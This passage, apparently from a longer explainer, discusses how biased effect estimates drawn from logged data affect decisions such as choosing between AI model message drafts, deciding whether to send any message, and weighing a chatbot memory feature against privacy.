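Errors in estimates from logs matter least when a company is choosing between two similar drafts, especially if the logged assistant sent both to similar users and the company can easily reverse the choice. If the drafts perform almost equally well, picking the wrong one does little harm. If one is much better, only a large difference in bias between the two estimates would hide that. But a large gap in the log isn't enough evidence that one draft is better, as the comforting message example showed.

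Deciding whether to send any message is harder than choosing between messages. Suppose we estimate from a log that, compared with no follow-up, one follow-up message raises the share of tenants who recover their money by eight percentage points and another by five. If both estimates are ten points too high, the true effects are −2 and −5 points. The ranking is right, but the company should send neither message. Surveys that include only users of companion chatbots have a similar limitation, because researchers can use them to compare heavy users with light ones but not with people who don't use the chatbots.

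Decisions that weigh a benefit against a drawback depend on the size of the effect as well as its sign. If a typical Facebook campaign had to increase purchases by 40% to cover its cost, an advertiser would cancel it based on double machine learning's median estimate of 24% but continue it based on matching's 64%. An AI company has the same difficulty when it decides whether a new memory feature improves users' lives enough to justify the loss of privacy.

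Errors in these estimates matter most in decisions about how to respond to people in serious distress. Acting on an estimate with the wrong sign could harm them. The messages they get are also especially likely to depend on notes that the log leaves out, which can bias the estimate.
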